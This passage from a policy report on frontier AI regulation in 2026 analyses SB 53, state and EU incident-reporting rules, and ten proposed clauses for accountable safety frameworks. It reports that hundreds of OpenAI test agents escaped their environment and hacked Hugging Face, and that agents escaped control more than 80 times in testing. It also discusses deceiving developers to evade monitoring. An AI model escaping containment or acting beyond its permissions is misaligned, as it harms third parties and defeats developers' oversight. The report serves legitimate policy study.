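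Unlike the voluntary commitments, the freeze had a judge outside the company and a serious consequence, but it was not based on a published rule, and the public saw little of the evidence. It also did nothing to make other developers' tests easier to check. By early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the access framework, so a developer could not be sure what voluntary cooperation involved or what would happen if it declined.

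A federal statute could replace much of the state system, and bills such as the FRONTIER Act were still pending in Congress in early December. The states have prepared for such a statute. California may let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of its own, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The Illinois senate's version would accept a federal substitute only if the federal law also required independent audits at least as demanding as the state's.

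The White House has meanwhile tried to limit state AI laws through an executive order of December 2025, which relies on lawsuits by the Justice Department and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, so the laws remain in place unless a court or Congress removes them. The order could still discourage other states from passing similar laws, particularly those that need the broadband money. Hochul signed the RAISE Act anyway, little more than a week after the order, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026).

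### The Hugging Face incident

The first serious test of these laws came in July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating experimental models when hundreds of its AI agents escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Lecher (2026), in *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, puts the number of agents at 700. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI has said it realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

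California officials nevertheless said that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported. The statute recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
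- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Nobody died or was injured, and no one has estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion. Only the last category could plausibly have applied. It would have required evidence that the agents had deceived OpenAI, not just exploited a weakness in the test environment, and that the episode had made a catastrophe materially more likely. The law also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it.

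Three of the four categories therefore require serious harm to have already happened. This is an odd choice for a law about catastrophes, because failures that do little damage give the most useful warning. OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face incident, which showed that hundreds of agents could escape and attack another company, but it would have had to report it within 15 days if the agents had injured one person.

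The vetoed SB 1047 might have covered the incident, because its definition included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could still have disputed how much the risk had risen, but it could not have settled the matter by pointing out that nobody was hurt. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the earlier bill.

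The newer state laws may not help much. The Illinois senate's version repeats California's four categories almost word for word, so an identical attack in 2027 would probably fall below its threshold too, and the 72-hour deadline would not apply. Illinois does improve on when the clock starts, which is once a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. California's clock starts when the developer "discovers" the incident. OpenAI's engineers noticed unusual network traffic in May and understood it only in July. In a case like that, California's clock might not start until July.

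OpenAI, a Californian company, notified the EU of an attack that California's own safety law did not require it to report. The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody has been hurt. The notification doesn't prove that OpenAI was legally required to send it, because the EU AI Act exempts some research and testing done before a model goes on the market.

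### Gaps in incident reporting

A confidential notice only begins an investigation. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, points out that EU rules don't require an independent outside investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry. The public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies that rogue agents had breached, none of which relied on a state's mandatory reporting system.

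GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This would address the Hugging Face problem directly, but officials would have to read far more reports. According to the complaint, OpenAI has told California's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If ten developers each reported 80 such cases a year, officials would receive 800, or about 15 a week. A small expert team could probably manage that if companies ranked the cases by severity and didn't report every failed command. Singer and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, also want California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

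GovAI wants independent investigations of the most serious cases and near misses. OpenAI's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack produced useful lessons, but it was voluntary and limited in scope, so important questions remained open. Investigators would also need evidence, so GovAI proposes rules on what data developers must keep and better ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it. A legislature could adopt these requirements without settling what counts as a safe model. They would also help victims, because the owner of an attacked website may otherwise not know whom to call.

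Companies may hide near misses if every report could lead to a penalty. GovAI suggests a trial of legal protection for developers that report early and candidly. Similarly, American aviation regulators generally don't punish pilots who promptly report accidental violations to a confidential NASA programme. AI developers are richer than pilots and have more to gain by taking risks, so the protection should probably not cover reckless testing or repeated failures of the same kind. The brief also recommends that developers plan repairs and that someone confirm they carry them out, which would prevent a company from repeatedly reporting the same weakness without fixing it.

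### Investigations, penalties and changed practice

By early December 2026, no fine had been publicly reported under any of the four laws. The strongest official action against a frontier developer relied on older law. In August, California opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and in late September it served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states demanding more openness from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

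California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of its complaint cites state unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped, and broke its own internal policies. It is seeking civil penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. No court has yet tested these allegations.

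The choice of the older unfair-competition law makes sense because it lets a court issue an injunction, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter far more than a million dollars. Penalties under that law are at most $2,500 per violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. SB 53 expressly leaves other legal remedies in place, and it may still play a part because an unfair-competition claim can rest on the breach of another statute.

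The investigation also shows how hard it is for a state to check a company's disclosures. SB 53 gives officials no express right to inspect a model or its logs, so the attorney general used subpoenas. According to the complaint, OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this alleged obstruction as central to the case. If the allegation is true, even a state with legal powers can struggle to get evidence that an embedded evaluator might see on the first day, though the state, unlike an evaluator, can ask a judge to compel an answer.

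OpenAI changed its practices after the attack. In August it promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on access to the internet and model weights, and more computing power for monitoring its models' written reasoning. These measures address the failures directly, but so far the evidence for them comes mainly from the company itself. It is also unclear how well the monitoring works. According to Johnson, METR told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

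OpenAI's attitude to regulation changed too. It had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the act (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also links the request to the Hugging Face incident. The request wasn't necessarily selfless, since stricter rules could burden OpenAI's competitors as well. The attack and the publicity probably had more to do with these changes than SB 53, which had not required a report.

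Defenders of the laws can fairly reply that it is too early to judge them. By December, SB 53 had been in force for less than a year, and the Commission had been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months. European competition cases often take years, so the lack of a fine is weak evidence that the AI Office is lenient. But the Hugging Face attack wasn't covered because of the wording of California's definition, and that gap will remain unless the legislature changes it.

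At least 12 companies had published safety frameworks before SB 53 came into force, so opponents can argue that disclosure had improved before the laws took effect. But some of that voluntary improvement may have been early compliance, since the EU's duties had applied since August 2025 and Newsom had signed SB 53 in September. Other kinds of disclosure were getting worse at the time, according to Stanford's transparency index.

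California must publish anonymised summaries of the incident reports it receives, starting in January 2027. One developer has acknowledged more than 80 failures to keep its models under control, so a summary with hardly any incidents would more likely mean that the law requires too little reporting than that developers had kept their models under control.

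## What a credible framework must contain, and how existing ones compare

California's law did not cover the Hugging Face attack because of how it defines an incident, and careful researchers disagreed about the 2023 commitments because many of the commitments were vague. To pass the accountability test, a framework needs clauses that two people would judge the same way independently. Wang and colleagues recommend that every commitment state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it.

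### Ten clauses

Each clause below makes two demands. A framework meets the clause if it contains both, and partly meets it if it contains one.

1. **Coverage.** The rules bind every developer whose model passes a published threshold, whether or not the developer signed anything. Somebody outside the company can add a model that falls below the threshold but is just as capable.
2. **Triggers.** The developer tests a covered model before releasing it. It also tests the model before using it for its own work.
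3. **Red teaming.** The framework lists the harms that testers have to try to cause. It also sets a minimum number of outside testers, working days and distinct approaches.
4. **Benchmarks.** With each score, the developer reports the model version, the software around it, the number of questions and tries, and the margin of error. It reports every run, including the bad ones.
5. **Publication.** The developer finishes a report on its tests by the day of release. It publishes the results, apart from details that it can justify removing.
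6. **Assessors.** An outside assessor gets the same access as employees who do comparable work. The developer can neither choose the assessor nor change its conclusions.
7. **Incidents.** The developer reports serious failures to an outside body within a fixed number of days. This includes failures that hurt nobody and failures during testing.
8. **Acting on results.** The developer knows before the tests begin which result will stop a release. Somebody outside the company can stop the release if the developer disagrees.
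9. **Penalties.** Somebody other than the developer can fine it for breaking the rules. The maximum fine rises with the developer's revenue.
10. **Changes.** The developer publishes every change to its own safety rules, with reasons. Somebody outside the company can reject a change that weakens them.

The coverage clause identifies developers by their models because a list of signatories can easily include the wrong companies. Wang and colleagues note that the White House asked the same things of companies with very different businesses, including some that mostly do not develop models. The trigger clause covers a developer's own use of a model because risks now emerge earlier, while the model is still in development, according to the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). Under the assessor clause, a company could correct factual errors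 in a draft, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, but the assessor would decide what the evidence meant.

### One promise, rewritten

In the first of the 2023 commitments, companies promised the White House a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" that would draw on outside specialists. The promise applied to major public releases, and a list of five kinds of hazard followed. A checkable version might read:

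> Before anyone outside the test team uses a covered model, at least five testers from outside the company attack it for at least 20 working days, with at least four days on each of the five listed hazards. None of the testers has worked for the company in the past two years, and each hazard has at least one tester with three years' professional experience in a relevant field. The company keeps complete logs for five years. By the day of release, it publishes the number of testers, days, attempts and distinct approaches for each hazard, and the number and severity of the failures the testers found.

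Suppose a company hires four outside testers for two weeks, and they spend all their time on cyberattacks. Under the 2023 wording, the company could call this a specialised and detailed regime, and nobody could prove otherwise. Under the new wording, the company is one tester and ten working days short, and has left four of the five hazards untested. It must also publish the figures, so it can't stay silent about whether it met the requirements.

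The numbers in the rewritten clause are only examples, and nobody has shown that 20 days is enough. Five testers working for 20 days at £1,000 a day each would cost £100,000. A frontier developer could easily afford that for a new model but not for every weekly update, so a real standard would need a shorter test for small changes.

A company could still comply with the red-teaming clause but weaken the test, for example by hiring qualified people and giving them a heavily restricted version of the model. An assessor with access to the logs would have a good chance of noticing this, so the red-teaming clause works well only alongside the clause on assessors.

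### Five frameworks compared

The marks below describe what each framework contained in early December 2026, not how well companies followed it. The White House column uses the September 2023 wording. The EU column combines the AI Act with the Code of Practice that helps companies comply with it.

| Clause | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Planned Standards Authority | EU Code of Practice, with the AI Act | California's SB 53 |
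|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Coverage | Absent | Absent | Not yet known | Met | Partly met |
| 2. Triggers | Partly met | Partly met | Not yet known | Partly met | Partly met |
| 3. Red teaming | Partly met | Absent | Not yet known | Partly met | Absent |
| 4. Benchmarks | Absent | Absent | Not yet known | Partly met | Absent |
| 5. Publication | Partly met | Partly met | Not yet known | Partly met | Met |
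| 6. Assessors | Absent | Absent | Not yet known | Partly met | Absent |
| 7. Incidents | Absent | Absent | Not yet known | Partly met | Partly met |
| 8. Acting on results | Absent | Partly met | Not yet known | Met | Partly met |
| 9. Penalties | Absent | Absent | Not yet known | Met | Partly met |
| 10. Changes | Absent | Partly met | Not yet known | Partly met | Partly met |

No framework fully meets the clauses on triggers, red teaming, benchmarks, assessors, incidents or changes. The EU has the strongest powers, but it sets no minimum length for a red-teaming exercise. California has a firm publication deadline but no rules on how to run the tests behind the published results. A developer could therefore obey either law with tests that an expert would consider thin, although in the EU the Commission could object.

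The Seoul commitments improve on the White House text in two ways. Companies agreed to hold back models whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. They also agreed to explain changes in their approach through public updates, so a company that quietly weakens its framework breaks a promise. But the full text, in AGORA's copy, lets each company assess whether its own model is below the threshold. Companies also affirm a commitment to external red teaming, but the text sets no minimum or terms of access for it. They have to explain only "how, if at all," outsiders help check whether they follow their own frameworks, so a company could comply by saying that no outsiders do.

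Under the Seoul text, companies may also withhold sensitive commercial information if they judge that publishing it would harm them out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld details with trusted outsiders, such as their home governments, but only "as appropriate".

Three judgments in the table are especially open to dispute. The most important is the decision to count the AI Act with the code. Signing the code is voluntary, but all three of the EU's "met" marks depend on powers in the Act, so the code alone would not fully meet any clause. Those marks are therefore not evidence of what a voluntary text can achieve by itself. Counting the two together makes more sense for a developer deciding how to behave, because the Commission can act against the developer whether or not it signs the code.

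The EU's mark for acting on results is also debatable, because each company chooses how much risk it will accept and could choose a level high enough to pass its own test. The table marks the clause as met because the Commission can reject the company's judgement and take the model off the market. Nobody yet knows how readily the Commission would use that power against a popular model. Someone who thinks a regulator should set the level would mark the clause as partly met.

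The third is the column for the planned Authority. Stan reported that its standards would cover testing, incident reports and auditors, so a generous reader could mark three clauses as partly met, though the list doesn't include any rules yet. An incident standard might require a report within a day or within a year, and a certified auditor might see a company's logs or only its promotional material. Because membership is voluntary, the Authority can't fully meet the clause on coverage.

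Adding up the marks would be misleading because the clauses don't matter equally. A framework with excellent benchmark rules but no penalty fails the accountability test. Modest testing rules backed by a strong regulator could pass, and the regulator could improve the rules later.

### The newest White House promises

The voluntary accord that six companies signed in September 2026, the Joint Commitment, is too unfinished to score fairly, but the ten clauses show what its final version would need. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks in the two-page text:

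- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by covering training as well as release, and by explicitly requiring companies to prevent unintended hacking. The board committee is also useful, since a safety team that reports only to the managers in charge of a launch can find its warnings ignored. But directors owe their duties to the company, so the committee can't replace an outside judge.

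The White House has since said that the companies will establish minimum standards for oversight by 31 January 2027, according to the Russian state news outlet Sputnik (*US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027*, 2026). If the companies publish those standards, readers can check them against the clauses on red teaming, benchmarks and assessors. A standard that requires "robust testing" by "qualified experts" would leave the accord about as vague as the 2023 commitments.

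Penalties are the largest gap. Duball reports that the accord came with no enforcement mechanism. When President Trump named the agencies that could deal with misuse of the models, he listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The omission matters because the FTC is the agency most clearly able to act if a signatory makes false claims about its audits. It still has that power, but companies may reasonably conclude that the administration does not plan to use it.

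### What the industry can supply and what needs a public power

The industry could write the clauses on triggers, red teaming, benchmarks, publication and incidents without anyone's permission. Its engineers know which details change a score, and members could start following the rules as soon as they agreed on them. Voluntary commitments can also be specific. Wang and colleagues found that the commitments the White House obtained in 2024 on image-based sexual abuse already followed some of their recommendations.

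This would be a valuable contribution, because the two laws in the table are weakest on how to test. If the Authority wrote those five clauses in full and the EU's existing powers backed them, the combination would meet eight of the ten clauses, with the EU supplying coverage, acting on results, and penalties. The remaining clauses, on assessors and changes, both need companies and a public authority to cooperate. A company has to open its systems to an assessor chosen by someone else. It can publish its reasons for weakening a rule, but an outside body must be able to refuse the change.

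An industry body could partly satisfy these two clauses by contract. Members could agree to let the body assign assessors from a pool, pay them from a common fund and publish their conclusions without asking the company first. The standard terms of engagement that Brundage and colleagues recommend would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. Members could also let a panel of outsiders veto any change that weakened their safety frameworks. But the members would still control the contract and could rewrite it when the panel became inconvenient.

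Members could agree to pay fines too, but they would have to make leaving expensive. For example, each member could pay a deposit when it joined and lose it if it left during an investigation, though the Authority's founders have announced no such plan. The deposit would have to be €600 million to match the EU's maximum fine for a developer with €20 billion in turnover. Companies that spend far more than that on computing power could probably raise the money, and their willingness to pay it would be strong evidence that they meant to keep their promises. A deposit that large would keep smaller developers out and strengthen the complaint that the body is a cartel, so the amount would have to depend on revenue.

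No contract can bind a developer that refuses to sign it. Only a public authority can require every frontier developer to take part, compel a reluctant company to hand over its logs, or remove a dangerous model from a national market. An industry body could ask its members to hold back a model, but a joint decision to stop a competitor might break competition law. The clause on coverage therefore depends entirely on public authority, and the clauses on acting on results and on penalties need it when a company would rather leave the framework than comply.

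Companies can meet only part of the incident clause on their own. They can agree to report near misses, and they would learn a lot from each other's mistakes. But they can't protect each other from prosecution over what a report reveals, so any legal protection for candid reports has to come from a public authority.

Governments can supply part of the missing power as customers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the frontier AI they buy, with especially strict requirements in fields such as health and defence. They also suggest requiring frontier developers to have explicit insurance for AI risks. A purchasing rule can cite a published standard and let the government cancel the contract if the supplier breaks it. Such a rule affects only companies that want government work, and it doesn't stop them from selling the same model to other customers.

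An expert public body without regulatory power is another partial answer. The AI Security Institute has tested frontier models for three years and wants to help the industry develop best practices that could later become formal technical standards. It says it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. Its involvement could make the clauses on testing much better and less dependent on the companies' preferences, but it would leave the clauses on coverage and penalties unmet.
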